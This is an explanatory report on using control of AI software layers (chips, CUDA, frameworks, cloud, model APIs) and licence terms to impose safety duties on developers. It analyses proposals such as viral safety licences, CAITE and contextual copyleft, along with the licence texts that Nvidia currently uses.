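# Using Control of Foundational AI Software to Impose Safety Obligations

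## The idea, the layers of AI software and the basics of licensing

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems rarely write all their own software. They build on components that other people maintain: programs that drive the chips, code libraries for training models, rented computers, and finished models that they reach over the internet. These layers form the software stack. Whoever supplies a component is "upstream" of the people who build on it, who are "downstream". A handful of companies and foundations are upstream of most AI developers in the world.

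If nearly every AI developer depends on the same few software components, can the owners of those components make safety duties a condition of use? An owner could, for example, let people use its software only if they test their models for dangerous behaviour or submit to an outside audit. A government could act through the owner, or attach the duty to the technology by law. In *A Viral License for AI Safety*, Vendrov and Kozak observe that AI research is cumulative. Most projects extend existing code and models, and the people who wrote that code ask for almost nothing in return. Vendrov and Kozak propose that they ask for safety practices, under terms that pass automatically to everyone who builds on their code, directly or indirectly.

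Whether this could work depends first on who owns what.

### One product, from application to chip

Suppose a company of ten people sells clinics a program that turns a doctor's notes into a letter to the patient. The company owns the top layer, the application, which consists of the screens, the instructions to the model and the link to the clinic's records. The application is a small part of the code that runs when the doctor uses the program.

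A large language model writes the letter. The company probably reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets its program send text to the model owner's computers and get text back. Three US companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead this layer among business customers, but published estimates of their shares come from investors and differ. Menlo Ventures (2025), which has invested in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had 32% of enterprise use in mid-2025, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. A later survey by the venture capital firm a16z put OpenAI at about 56% of enterprise spending. The estimates differ partly because Menlo Ventures measured use and a16z measured spending.

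The company could also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may copy, and run it without asking a model provider for anything. Hugging Face is a large public repository for such models, with more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026) announced the purchase on Nvidia's blog, in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, and promised that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to build on Hugging Face or deploy through it. Even so, the purchase would give one company a position at the model layer and the two lowest layers of the stack.

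Below the model is the cloud, the rented computers on which the model and usually the application run. Synergy Research Group estimated that in the third quarter of 2026 Amazon had 26% of a $168 billion market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, with Alibaba and Oracle at 4% each (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Those figures cover all cloud services, and AI computing alone is more concentrated. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

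The engineers who built the model used a framework, a code library for constructing and training AI models. The most popular framework is PyTorch, which Meta's researchers created in 2016 and the non-profit PyTorch Foundation now hosts. *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026) lists five other projects under the same foundation, including vLLM, which runs finished models for many users at once, and Safetensors, a file format for storing them. According to the *torch* page of the download counter pepy.tech, PyTorch was downloaded 61.4 million times in 30 days in the autumn of 2026. That count includes automated test systems that repeatedly reinstall the library, so it doesn't reliably show how many people use PyTorch. Meta (2025) claimed that PyTorch accounted for 63% of training models and 70% of research implementations, but those figures are more than a year old.

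Google's JAX is the main alternative among large developers. *Building production AI on Google Cloud TPUs with JAX* (Iyer and Kilaru, 2025) names Anthropic, xAI and Apple as users, but calls JAX only "one of the tools" they use. So the letter-writing company may well depend on PyTorch, JAX or both, and may never learn which.

When the chips come from Nvidia, the framework passes its calculations to CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software for programming its processors. Nvidia's *20 Years of CUDA* puts the number of CUDA developers at 6 million, while its *2026 Highlights* (2026) puts it at over 4 million. Computer Weekly reported that Huang, then chief executive, said at the company's 2026 conference that hundreds of millions of processors and systems run CUDA. Many of those will have nothing to do with AI.

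The last layer is the chip. Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter to 25 October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. Epoch AI also tracks competing chips from Google (TPUs), Amazon (Trainium and Inferentia), AMD (Instinct) and the Chinese company Huawei (Ascend). These chips do not need CUDA, which limits what Nvidia could demand through it. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, and that its lead came from TPUs of its own design. PyTorch has also become less tied to Nvidia. In October 2026, PyTorch (2026) announced software that lets the framework run natively on Google's and Amazon's chips.

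### Three kinds of control

Owning a component can mean several things, and an owner may be strong in one respect and helpless in another.

Legal terms are the most familiar kind of control. The owner sets rules in a licence or contract and can sue a user who breaks them.

The second kind is the practical power to withhold something: an account, a new version, a security fix, a shipment of chips. It doesn't require a court, and it works best where the user must keep coming back. An API provider sees every request and can refuse the next one. The maintainer of downloaded software can't cut off a user this way, because the copy on the user's machine keeps working, but that copy becomes outdated, and in AI this happens fast. In the three weeks after the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the vLLM developers raised the rate at which their software served the model by a factor of 5.3, according to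 Simpson. A company stuck on the older copy would have paid several times as much per letter, unless its own engineers could make the same improvements.

State jurisdiction is the third kind. A government can impose bans and requirements on people who use a technology, whether or not its owner agrees. The United States is in a good position to do this because most of the companies named above are American. Its foreign direct product rule, for instance, covers goods made abroad with specified US technology or software. But this power extends only to people the government can punish, and Chinese developers can get cloud services and chips from Alibaba and Huawei, which are based in China.

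Nvidia's *EULA* (2026), the end-user licence agreement for CUDA, sets rules on use, reserves Nvidia's right to change the software or withdraw it from a country, and requires users to obey US export law.

The layers below the application differ mainly in the first two kinds of control:

| Layer | Main owners | What binds the user | What the owner can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | A contract with each customer | Every further request |
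| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | A contract with each customer | The running machines and the data on them |
| Framework | PyTorch Foundation; Google for JAX | A public licence with very few terms | Future official versions |
| CUDA | Nvidia | A proprietary licence | Future versions, and permission to keep using the present one |
| Chip | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | A sale, or rental through a cloud | New supply, but not chips already sold |

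Frameworks are free, open and shared among competitors. This makes them an attractive place for a universal safety rule, but it also leaves their owners with very little power over the people who use them. API and cloud providers have much more power over their own customers, though a customer who dislikes the terms can try another provider.

### How a software licence works

Copyright protects code as soon as a programmer writes it. Others may not copy, modify or distribute the code without the owner's permission, even if it is on a public website, apart from exceptions such as fair use in US law. A licence grants this permission, and the owner may limit what it allows.

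Most AI code carries a permissive licence, such as MIT, BSD or Apache 2.0. These licences let users do almost anything with the code, including selling it in a closed product, as long as they keep the copyright notices. The licences pepy.tech lists for PyTorch are permissive.

Copyleft is stricter. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which Richard Stallman wrote for the GNU free-software project, anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code must release the whole program under the GPL too. The rule still applies however many times the code is copied. Vendrov and Kozak want to use the same mechanism to require safety practices instead of free access to source code. One reader objected that large companies keep GPL software out of their products and write their own version.

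Two limits of copyright matter for AI. The ordinary GPL takes effect on distribution, so a company that runs modified code on its own servers and sells only the results does not have to release its source code. Most commercial AI reaches its users this way. A variant, the AGPL, extends the duty to modified software that people use over a network. Copyright also protects code as written but not its function, so a rival may write a different program that does the same job. A model trained with PyTorch is not obviously a copy of PyTorch, any more than a novel is a copy of the word processor used to write it. A licence meant to govern trained models would have to name them in its terms, because it could not count on copyright to cover them by default.

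Lawyers distinguish between conditions and promises. A condition limits the permission, as in "you may copy this code provided that you do X". Someone who copies the code without doing X has no permission and may be infringing copyright, and a court can order them to stop. A promise is a separate undertaking by someone who already has permission. Breaking it is only a breach of contract, and the usual remedy is money for the loss suffered. This difference could be decisive for safety duties, because if a developer skips a safety test, the owner of the framework has probably lost nothing that a court could put a figure on.

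Another weakness of contracts is that they bind only the parties who made them. Suppliers get round this with a flow-down clause, which obliges a customer to impose the same terms on its own customers. Nvidia, for example, requires developers who ship parts of CUDA inside an application to do so under terms consistent with its own. If one company forgets the clause or never enforces it, those further down the chain may not be bound at all. The GPL avoids this problem because each recipient gets a licence directly from the original authors.

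Finally, users of open code can avoid new terms by staying on an older version or by starting a fork, which is an independent continuation of a project from an earlier copy. New terms apply to new versions, and people who hold an older copy under a permissive licence can generally keep using it, improve it and pass it on. Suppose the PyTorch Foundation attached a testing duty to version 2.16, which it plans to release before the end of 2026. Version 2.15 and everything before it would remain available on the old terms. Many users would not have to change anything, since the most downloaded release in pepy.tech's count for the latest quarter was the much older 2.6.0, with 13.8% of downloads.

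### Bans and duties

A licence term can ban a harmful use, such as unlawful surveillance, or impose a positive duty, which requires the developer to act. For example, the developer might have to test a model before release, hire an auditor, report serious incidents, or publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers the company will measure and what it will do if it finds them.

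Most clauses now in force are bans. The use restrictions in Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), a family of licences for AI models, are bans, and Nvidia's CUDA licence also relies mainly on them, though it adds a few duties, such as reporting known violations. Most AI safety proposals need clauses that impose duties, because forbidding misuse does little to stop a well-meaning developer from releasing a model with a dangerous flaw that nobody looked for.

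Duties are also harder to write. Somebody has to decide what counts as an adequate test, who checks it, who pays, and how large a project must be before the duty applies, since a student and OpenAI may download the same library. The standard must change as testing methods improve, but the licence on a released copy stays the same. Vendrov and Kozak conceded that an audit clause is difficult without an outside body to do the audits. A ban is easy to write as a condition, by permitting everything except X, but a duty to report an accident two years after the download looks more like a promise, which carries a weaker legal remedy.

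Evidence that a ban has worked or failed therefore applies only partly to duties. Nobody has yet attached a full set of safety duties to a component that most AI developers depend on, so all the evidence is indirect. It comes from written proposals, licences in force, court cases, and users' reactions when projects changed their terms. It also comes from measurements of whether licence terms survive in model repositories, engineering work on replacing CUDA and the frameworks, cases where providers cut off customers, export controls, and contracts that already pass safety duties from one company to the next.

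## Proposals for licences that spread safety duties

Researchers have published four main designs for licences that would pass obligations along with AI code, data or models. Vendrov and Kozak's viral licence would attach safety practices such as audits to shared code. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022), Contractor, McDuff and colleagues proposed that developers forbid the uses they consider harmful. They first circulated the paper in 2020, and several of them belong to the group behind the RAIL licences. Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE), which Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed in *Science* in 2023, would add a shared enforcement body. Schmit and Wagner explain the scheme to general readers in Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights*. The newest design, "contextual copyleft", would extend copyleft terms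 from open-source code to the AI models trained on it. Shanklin, Hine and colleagues proposed it in *The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (2025).

Of the four designs, only behavioural use licensing has been put into practice, through RAIL. The other three are still proposals. Analysing a proposal can show that its parts fit together, but not that developers would accept its terms.

### The parts such a licence needs

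Suppose the PyTorch Foundation wanted everyone who trains a model with PyTorch to test it for dangerous behaviour. The licence would have to specify the event that triggers this duty, such as training a model above a certain size. It would also have to describe the test precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had done it. If the duty should also apply to companies that build on the finished model, the licence terms would have to pass to them along with the model. Someone would have to look for violations and act on them, and violators would have to face a penalty. The foundation would also have to be willing to do all this, even though the licence would earn it no money and it might lose users.

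The four designs supply these parts in different ways:

| Part | Viral safety licence | CAITE | Behavioural use licence | Contextual copyleft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Building on the code or model | Using the model or dataset | Accessing or using the software | Training a model on the code |
| Duty | Audits, review before release, best practices | Risk disclosure, labelling, reports of bias | Mostly bans, chosen by the owner | Disclosure of model design and training data |
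| Flow-down | Same or stricter licence for anything built on it | Copyleft terms | A copy of the licence with every copy of the software | Copyleft terms that extend to the model |
| Enforcer | A committee, with courts as a fallback | One body acting for many owners | Each owner | Each copyright holder |
| Sanction | Damages, court orders, a halt to publication | Fines, warnings, recalls | Loss of the licence, public notice | A copyright claim |
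| Owner's reason | Concern about safety | Ethical standards, shared resources | Concern about misuse | Control over the use of code |

### Duties that an outsider could check

Vendrov and Kozak list possible clauses and leave the drafting to lawyers. Under an audit clause, a private firm, an academic organisation or a regulator would examine the developer's work. A best-practices clause would require a fixed list of measures, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures. A "responsible non-disclosure" clause would require a developer to show its model to an outside safety researcher before release, or to warn the research community a week ahead and describe the model without handing over its code or weights (the trained parameters). Under a windfall clause, a company that became sufficiently successful would have to share some of its earnings with the rest of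 the world or with safety organisations.

Some of these duties would be much easier to check than others. A week's notice leaves a dated record, but red-teaming can be thorough or perfunctory, so the licence would need a standard for telling which it was. Vendrov and Kozak also consider commitments to broad principles, such as human rights and user privacy, but want these clearly separated from the enforceable clauses. They point out that environmental treaties seem to have worked best when they set specific milestones. One reader doubted that anyone could make such principles clear enough for a lawyer to decide whether his own employer was complying.

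Contractor and colleagues illustrate this problem with the licence for JSON, a common data format. It says that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". Most users can persuade themselves that they aren't doing evil, so the clause restrains almost nobody. Contractor and colleagues derive more specific clauses from the documentation of individual models. For example, the licence for a weather model trained on data from the north-eastern United States would forbid forecasts for other places, where the model performs badly. Other clauses, taken from a published declaration of AI ethics, are much vaguer. One forbids using the technology to spread "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda", which users could interpret in their own favour as easily as "evil".

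Their examples also include a few positive duties, such as telling people when the technology affected a decision about them and adding human staff if a company finds the system accidentally spreading falsehoods. CAITE goes further, and Schmit and Wagner suggest in Undark that it could require companies to assess and disclose the risks of their applications, label AI-generated video and report any bias they discover. These duties are closer to what most AI safety proposals need, though the article doesn't specify what would count as an adequate risk assessment.

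Contextual copyleft's duty is the easiest of the four to check, since a developer has either published its model's design and training data or it hasn't. But publishing them doesn't make the model safe. In *The case for contextual copyleft*, the journal version of their paper, Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2026) accept that open-source AI carries a higher risk of misuse and say regulation is essential alongside the licence. Vendrov and Kozak had already ruled out full public transparency because it could reveal too much to malicious people about how a system works. Contextual copyleft is therefore more useful for passing a duty on to the next developer than for creating safety duties.

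Disclosure also doesn't guarantee that the published information is true. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) proposes requiring reproducible builds, meaning that anyone who starts from the declared code, data and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical model. An outsider could then confirm how a developer made a model, but only by paying for a second training run, and the result wouldn't show whether the model was safe.

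A licence could also come to require tests invented after it was written. Many GPL projects let users choose "any later version" of the licence. Vendrov and Kozak consider a stricter rule, under which the newest version, including any tests it added, would bind everyone who had accepted an older one. Companies would then be agreeing to terms that had not yet been written. Vendrov and Kozak admit that the rule would probably put developers off, perhaps so much as to make it impractical.

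### How the terms would travel

Contractor and colleagues include a sample licence adapted from Apache 2.0. Anyone who accesses or uses the software accepts the licence, and anyone who distributes part of the software must include a complete copy of the licence. The restrictions cover the software and any "derivative works", a term the licence defines by US copyright law.

That definition leaves a gap when the software is a framework. A company that trained a model with the framework would have to obey the restrictions, but its customers might not be bound by the licence, since the model may not be a derivative work of the framework. Vendrov and Kozak use the broader phrase "build on this code", which could include training a model. But their rule covers results that a developer publishes, so, like the ordinary GPL, it might not apply to a company that sold access to a model on its own servers.

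Existing licences limit where an owner can add new terms. The GPL bars anyone who redistributes GPL code from imposing further restrictions, so Contractor and colleagues conclude that behavioural use clauses can't apply to such code. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes a fundamental conflict between the needs of safety governance and the norms of open-source licensing. Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, allows new clauses on derivative works. Most frameworks use permissive licences, so the PyTorch Foundation could probably add a safety clause to a new version with little legal difficulty. But developers couldn't combine that version with GPL code in a program they distribute.

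Contextual copyleft depends on whether a developer legally needs permission to train on somebody's code. Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development* reports the researchers' conclusion that the licence may be feasible under current law, provided that training on open-source software isn't fair use. If it is fair use, the developer doesn't need the licence and can ignore its terms. Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes the best-known licences for shared text and images, warns that its licences can't prohibit a use that a copyright exception allows. It thinks most training of generative models would be fair use in the United States.

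*AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026) lists conflicting US rulings on whether training is fair use. One court accepted that defence in a case against Anthropic, and another rejected it in a case against the legal research company Ross. Courts have also disagreed on whether a model contains copies of its training material. A UK court held that the image model Stable Diffusion doesn't, while a German court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright by storing song lyrics in its model. According to *Share Alike and ML*, IViR's study of EU law, a practical obstacle is that somebody first has to trace which works a developer used in training.

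A licence's safety duties may not carry over to a model made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's outputs. A participant in *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, observed that copyright law doesn't clearly treat the new model as a derivative of the old one.

Some open-source developers have responded with more modest measures. *Is it free software?* (rfontana, 2026), a comment on the news site LWN, quotes a notice for the calendar program Remind. If a model trained on Remind's code is legally a derivative work and fair use doesn't apply, the notice allows people to distribute the model only under the GPL. This adds no new obligation, because the same restriction would apply without the notice if the courts took that view.

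inno3's *An “AI Model Component” Note for Open Source Licenses*, which reached version 1.1 as a draft in June 2026, covers models that come bundled with a copyleft program. It treats the weights as part of the program and would have the distributor supply the information needed to modify them, including the code for training and evaluation. A recipient could then see how the developer tested the model, though the note doesn't require any tests. It exempts models that a program reaches through a public API, which is how the company in the earlier example obtains its letters for clinics. inno3 objects that contextual copyleft may reach beyond the licensed software and so break the accepted definition of open source. DigiconAsia's *Digital ethics researchers propose copyleft licensing for AI models* (2026) reported in the same month that contextual copyleft had no final licence text.

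Contextual copyleft would do little to help a framework owner, even if the courts accepted it. Only training a model on PyTorch's source code would trigger the licence, and a developer can use PyTorch to train a model without including that code in the training data.

Companies can still fail to pass on valid terms. Suppose a model developer must pass a framework owner's terms to the letter-writing company, which must pass them to a reseller, which must pass them to the clinics. If each does so 80% of the time (an invented figure), the terms reach about 51% of the clinics (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). To reach 90%, each company would have to pass them on about 96.5% of the time. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) describes a model that had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence although three of its 21 declared training datasets had share-alike terms, which require derivatives to keep the same obligations. Copyleft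 would legally bind the clinics even if a company in between failed to pass on the terms, but a clinic is unlikely to follow terms it has never seen.

### Who would judge and punish violations

Vendrov and Kozak suggest that a committee of respected people from AI safety and policy decide whether a developer has broken the licence. To avoid judging every case by hand, the committee could maintain an automatic benchmark for testing new code. This would take little effort, but developers could tune their systems to pass a known benchmark without making them safer. The courts would be the last resort, and Vendrov and Kozak accept that lawsuits wouldn't deter governments. For very serious violations, they raise the possibility of a clause requiring all participants to stop publishing work based on the licensed code. Such a clause would also punish developers who had obeyed the rules, giving them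 another reason to avoid the licence.

Contractor and colleagues leave enforcement to the owner of each piece of software. Their sample licence lets the owner end the licence, demand the return of every copy and announce the violation on its website for a year. The owner could also disable the software through instructions built into it, although a user with the source code could delete them. Contractor and colleagues doubt that enforcement by owners would always work, because an independent developer with little money can hardly sue a large corporation. Unenforced licences could then become another easy way for companies to look ethical. They suggest that developers publish lists of violations and share free legal help. They also note that an API provider can enforce its terms much more easily, by cutting off the customer.

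CAITE is largely a way to enforce licences when developers can't afford to sue. Many owners would give their enforcement rights to one quasi-governmental body, which Schmit and Wagner compare to a "patent troll", a company that buys patents to sue infringers. This body would be a "troll for good", accountable to AI developers. It could fine offenders, issue guidance, recall harmful models and reward people who report violations, including their own.

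Pooling developers' claims in one body would make enforcement more likely, since the body could afford investigators and lawyers that individual developers can't. The body's legal powers are less clear. Under US law, only the owner of an exclusive right under copyright can sue for infringement, so developers would have to transfer part of their copyright to the body, not merely the right to sue. US courts also generally refuse to enforce contractual penalties that aren't a reasonable estimate of the loss. A body with the power to fine people would therefore probably need legislation, although Schmit and Wagner present independence from traditional law as one of its advantages. They leave open who would run the body and where it would be based. If it depended on fines for income, it might pursue small companies that settle quickly rather than large ones that can afford to fight.

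### Whether a developer would comply

In the comments on Vendrov and Kozak's post, the reader who objected that large companies avoid GPL code also found it hard to imagine software so good that Google would accept viral terms to get it. Vendrov replied that the GPL is close to the worst case for a technology company because it destroys the company's ability to keep software proprietary, while most of the proposed safety clauses would add only a small overhead. He said the clause on later versions was an exception because it might give an outside party too much control over a company's future. The reader conceded that the original objection had been too general.

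They were disagreeing about costs, which a simple model makes easier to compare. Let C be what it costs a developer to comply and S what it costs to switch to other software. Let p be the probability that an enforcer catches and punishes a breach, and L what the developer then loses. A developer that wants the cheapest option complies only if

C ≤ S and C ≤ pL.

Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that compliance costs a developer $20 million (C), switching to other software costs $200 million, and a punished breach costs $100 million (L). Switching costs ten times as much as complying, so the developer has no reason to switch. But if the enforcer punishes only 5% of breaches, a breach costs $5 million on average, and the developer saves $15 million by ignoring the duty. Compliance is worthwhile only if the share of breaches punished (p) is at least C/L = 20/100, or 20%.

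Complying with the GPL might cost $1 billion for a company that depends on selling closed software, so it would rather spend $200 million on a replacement, as the reader expected. If a safety clause costs $2 million, as Vendrov's reply implies it might, a 2% chance of punishment is enough to make complying worthwhile. The GPL's history is therefore weak evidence about how companies would respond to a cheap duty, such as giving a week's notice before release. It is better evidence about expensive duties, which may well include the tests and audits that would do most for safety.

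S also affects the penalty, because if the main sanction is losing the right to use the software, L is roughly S, the cost of replacing it. The necessary p is 10% when both are $200 million, but rises to about 67% if replacement costs only $30 million. The owner of easily replaced software therefore can't threaten developers with much of a penalty. Once replacement costs less than compliance, better enforcement only encourages them to switch to other software.

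AI is making some software much cheaper to replace. Hatta argues that copyleft has always relied on rewriting being more expensive than compliance. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, the maintainer of chardet, a small Python library that detects how a file encodes its characters, used an AI coding agent to rewrite it in about five working days. He released the result under the permissive MIT licence instead of the LGPL, a less restrictive variant of the GPL. An analysis found less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that Blanchard had worked on the old code for too long to claim an independent rewrite, and no court has settled the matter. Hatta expects only the largest systems to keep the protection that high rewriting costs once gave all free software. CUDA and the main frameworks are far larger than chardet, but whether they still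 have that protection depends on the engineering evidence.

The model leaves out some reasons to comply. A developer may want to test its models anyway, which lowers the real value of C, and a public accusation may hurt it more than a court award. Contractor and colleagues expect many companies to police themselves, because their lawyers review software licences and want to avoid litigation. Those lawyers can also reject the software, as they have often done with GPL software.

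### Why an owner would impose the duty

Contractor and colleagues call adoption perhaps the most significant challenge for their proposal. They cite research showing that permissive licences attract more contributions from outside developers and may lead people to abandon competing projects with stricter terms. An owner who adds a safety duty therefore risks losing contributors as well as users. To make adoption easier, Contractor and colleagues propose licence generators, which let an owner choose clauses from a menu. The RAIL Initiative's *RAIL license generator frontend* now does this, but it only helps owners who already want such clauses.

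Schmit and Wagner hope that CAITE's growth will solve the problem. As more developers put their models and data under CAITE, a company that stayed outside would give up access to a larger pool of shared resources. This could work if the pool contained things that nobody could get elsewhere. But the first owners to join would gain little while the pool was still small.

*Evolutionary Software Licenses*, an essay that applies game theory to open-source licensing, gives a reason to doubt that the pool would keep growing. If every project used a strict copyleft licence, people who disliked the terms would start permissive rivals, which would gain a slight advantage from having fewer restrictions. If every project were permissive, companies would take code and give little back, so some projects would return to copyleft. The essay concludes that a mixture will persist. Programmers have a selfish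 reason to return to copyleft, because it protects them from companies that exploit their work. They would have less reason to return to a safety licence, because its duties mostly protect strangers.

Governments could give companies a reason to put safety duties in their licences. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers laws that would make the original developer of a model responsible for some of what others do with it. The developer might have to vet customers before letting them modify the model, monitor their changes, and build in a wider margin of safety if it permitted certain kinds of modification. A company under such a law would want matching terms in its licences, because it could be held responsible for its customers' failures. The law would also settle who had the authority to set the standard. Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that people who refuse an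 owner's terms lose the benefits of the software, and that licences may therefore entrench the power of those who already own it.

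## What the licences of CUDA, PyTorch and JAX require today

Nobody has yet put one of these designs into the licence of CUDA or a major framework, but Nvidia's contracts already contain many of the parts, including terms that pass to the next user, a duty to report violations, audits and termination. The licences of PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow, Google's older framework, contain almost none of them. The texts show only what the owners ask, not how many users comply or whether Nvidia has ever ended a licence because of how someone used AI.

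### The CUDA licence

The licence for CUDA 13.3, which Nvidia released in May 2026, covers both the toolkit for writing programs and the driver, which connects the operating system to the chip. Users may use them only for purposes that the licence, the law and "generally accepted practices or guidelines" permit. The last phrase goes further than the law, and Nvidia could argue that it rules out some reckless uses of AI. But it restricts only the purpose of the work, and training a chatbot is a generally accepted purpose whether or not the developer tests the result.

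Developers who ship parts of CUDA inside an application must also pass on terms consistent with the licence, report violations, enforce their own agreements with customers, and protect the "privacy, security and legal rights" of the people who use the application. This last duty is the closest the licence comes to a general safety duty, but Nvidia doesn't define how much protection is enough. These duties come with the right to distribute CUDA components, so a company that keeps CUDA on its own servers and sells access to a model through an API may never take them on, just as it can avoid the duties of the ordinary GPL.

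The licence mentions danger to life only in its terms on "Critical Applications", systems whose use or failure could threaten human life or cause catastrophic damage. Nvidia's examples include aircraft electronics, self-driving vehicles, military systems and medicine. Nvidia warns that it hasn't tested or certified CUDA for these uses, and makes developers solely responsible for meeting legal standards. It doesn't forbid the uses or require any particular test. Developers must also cover Nvidia's costs if someone sues over such a product, while Nvidia limits its own total liability to $10. If the letter-writing company ran its own model on Nvidia chips, its product for clinics might count as medical, and the company would carry this risk. The company might be more careful to avoid a large bill, but skipping a test that the law didn't require wouldn't by itself break the licence.

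The CUDA licence protects Nvidia's business in much more precise terms. Developers may use CUDA to build applications only for systems with Nvidia processors. They may not reverse engineer the output of Nvidia's tools to translate it for another company's chips, which restricts one way of building a translation layer. An outsider can often establish whether a developer has broken such a rule, whereas the meaning of "generally accepted practices" is open to dispute.

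Nvidia can end the licence if a user breaks any term and doesn't fix the problem within 30 days of a notice. If the user has violated Nvidia's intellectual property rights, it can do so immediately. If Nvidia added a safety term, the penalty for breaking it would therefore be the same as for most other breaches.

### The enterprise agreement and its "AI Ethics" clause

A separate contract, the Software License Agreement, covers Nvidia's business software, including AI Enterprise, a package of tools for building and running AI. This agreement, which Nvidia revised in May (Nvidia, 2026), gives the company more ways to supervise its customers than the CUDA licence does.

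| | CUDA licence | Enterprise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for the customer's own users | Consistent with Nvidia's, if the customer distributes CUDA components | At least as protective as Nvidia's, for both distributed and hosted products |
| Checking compliance | Customer must supply information that Nvidia reasonably requests | Annual audits, or more frequent ones after a violation; software may collect usage data |
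| Time to fix a breach | Usually 30 days | Usually 30 days, but five for unpaid fees |
| After termination | Customer stops using CUDA and destroys its copies; earlier distributions are unaffected | Customer stops using the software and destroys its copies, including licences its users hold |
| Changing the terms | Both sides must sign | Nvidia reserves the right to update the agreement |

The agreement covers hosted products, so a company that keeps the software on its own servers must still pass on the terms. Customers must also keep records for three years after the agreement ends, and pay for any audit that finds a material violation. These terms include much of what would be needed to enforce a safety licence.

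The safety content is a single sentence under the heading "AI Ethics". It requires customers to use the software consistently with a separate page of terms, Nvidia's *Trustworthy AI* (2024), which has two short paragraphs. In the first, Nvidia "encourages" developers to meet the legal and ethical requirements of their industry, take reasonable measures against bias and harm, and tell users about a product's nature and limitations. In the second, it prohibits unlawful uses, such as illegal surveillance, biometric data collection and harassment.

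The first paragraph covers roughly what a safety duty would, but it is only encouragement, so a developer who ignores it has probably not broken a contract. The second paragraph is binding but adds little, because the law already forbids these uses. The one possible exception is "intentionally misleading or deceiving others". Because this phrase lacks the word "illegal", Nvidia could argue that it covers lawful deception too, although it appears in a list of examples of unlawful uses. The prohibitions mainly add Nvidia as a second enforcer, since it could withdraw its software from someone the authorities hadn't prosecuted.

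Nvidia could turn the encouragements on its ethics page into duties by changing a few words, but existing customers might not have to follow the new version. The enterprise agreement adopts the "then-current" version of its product terms and support policy, but doesn't use that phrase for the ethics page. If a linked page conflicts with the agreement's main text, the main text prevails. A duty to publish test results, for example, might conflict with the agreement's ban on disclosing benchmark results for Nvidia's software without permission. Nvidia would do better to put any serious duty in the agreement itself.

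The limits on damages also protect Nvidia's commercial terms more clearly than its ethics terms. A customer's liability normally can't exceed what it paid for the product over the previous 12 months, or $100 for free software. This limit doesn't apply if the customer breaks the sections on the licence's scope and restrictions, which include the bans on copying and on developing competing products. The AI Ethics section isn't among these exceptions. Nvidia could try to argue that an ethics violation also breaks the restrictions, which require customers to obey the law and the rest of the agreement, and that the limit therefore doesn't apply.

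Nvidia has not recently strengthened these terms. *Change record* (2026), by the legal-document monitoring service ConductAtlas, lists only one affected clause in the revision of 1 September 2026, where Nvidia corrected "designati" to "designation".

### The guardrail clause that Nvidia dropped

Nvidia went further in the licences for its own AI models. Its June 2024 licence included the same kind of encouragement as the ethics page (Nvidia, 2024). The April 2025 version had a stricter term on guardrails, the built-in limits meant to stop a model from doing harm. Anyone who bypassed, disabled or weakened a guardrail automatically lost the right to use the model, according to a copy of the licence hosted by the software company Wind River. Another licence from the same month, which covered a wider group of models, also prohibited bypassing guardrails (Nvidia, 2025).

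This rule could easily catch people who meant no harm, because further training can accidentally weaken a model's guardrails. In October 2025, Nvidia (2025) added an exception for users who put in a "substantially similar" guardrail suited to their purpose. Anyone who removed a protection then had to replace it, which made the ban close to a positive duty. Nvidia didn't explain how to judge similarity, so in practice the developer would judge it first, and Nvidia might never learn of the decision.

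The October licence had two other features that a safety licence could use. It made all the user's rights "explicitly conditioned" on full compliance, which gave Nvidia a better argument that a violator was infringing copyright and not just breaking a promise. It also let Nvidia update the terms to comply with new laws or regulations, and users then had to accept the changes or stop using the model. A government might have used that clause to extend a new law, such as one requiring safety tests, to people who had already downloaded a model.

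Nvidia then moved towards simpler terms. In December, Nvidia (2025) issued a separate licence for its Nemotron language models. The ScanCode licence database classes this licence as permissive. The general model licence that Nvidia (2026) published in April has no guardrail or ethics clause and gives Nvidia no right to update the terms. Its permission is irrevocable unless the user sues someone for patent or copyright infringement over the model, so Nvidia no longer uses the threat of termination in this licence to protect guardrails.

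In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, announced that Nvidia would use a permissive licence called OpenMDW-1.1 for future releases in four model families. These are Nemotron, Cosmos (simulation of physical environments), Isaac GR00T (robotics) and Ising (quantum computing). According to *For Approval*, an application to the Open Source Initiative, anyone who distributes a model under OpenMDW-1.1 need only keep the licence text and notices. By August, Nvidia listed Nemotron 3, Cosmos 3, Ising and the driving model Alpamayo under OpenMDW, but still listed GR00T and its biology and weather models under the older Nvidia licence or Apache 2.0.

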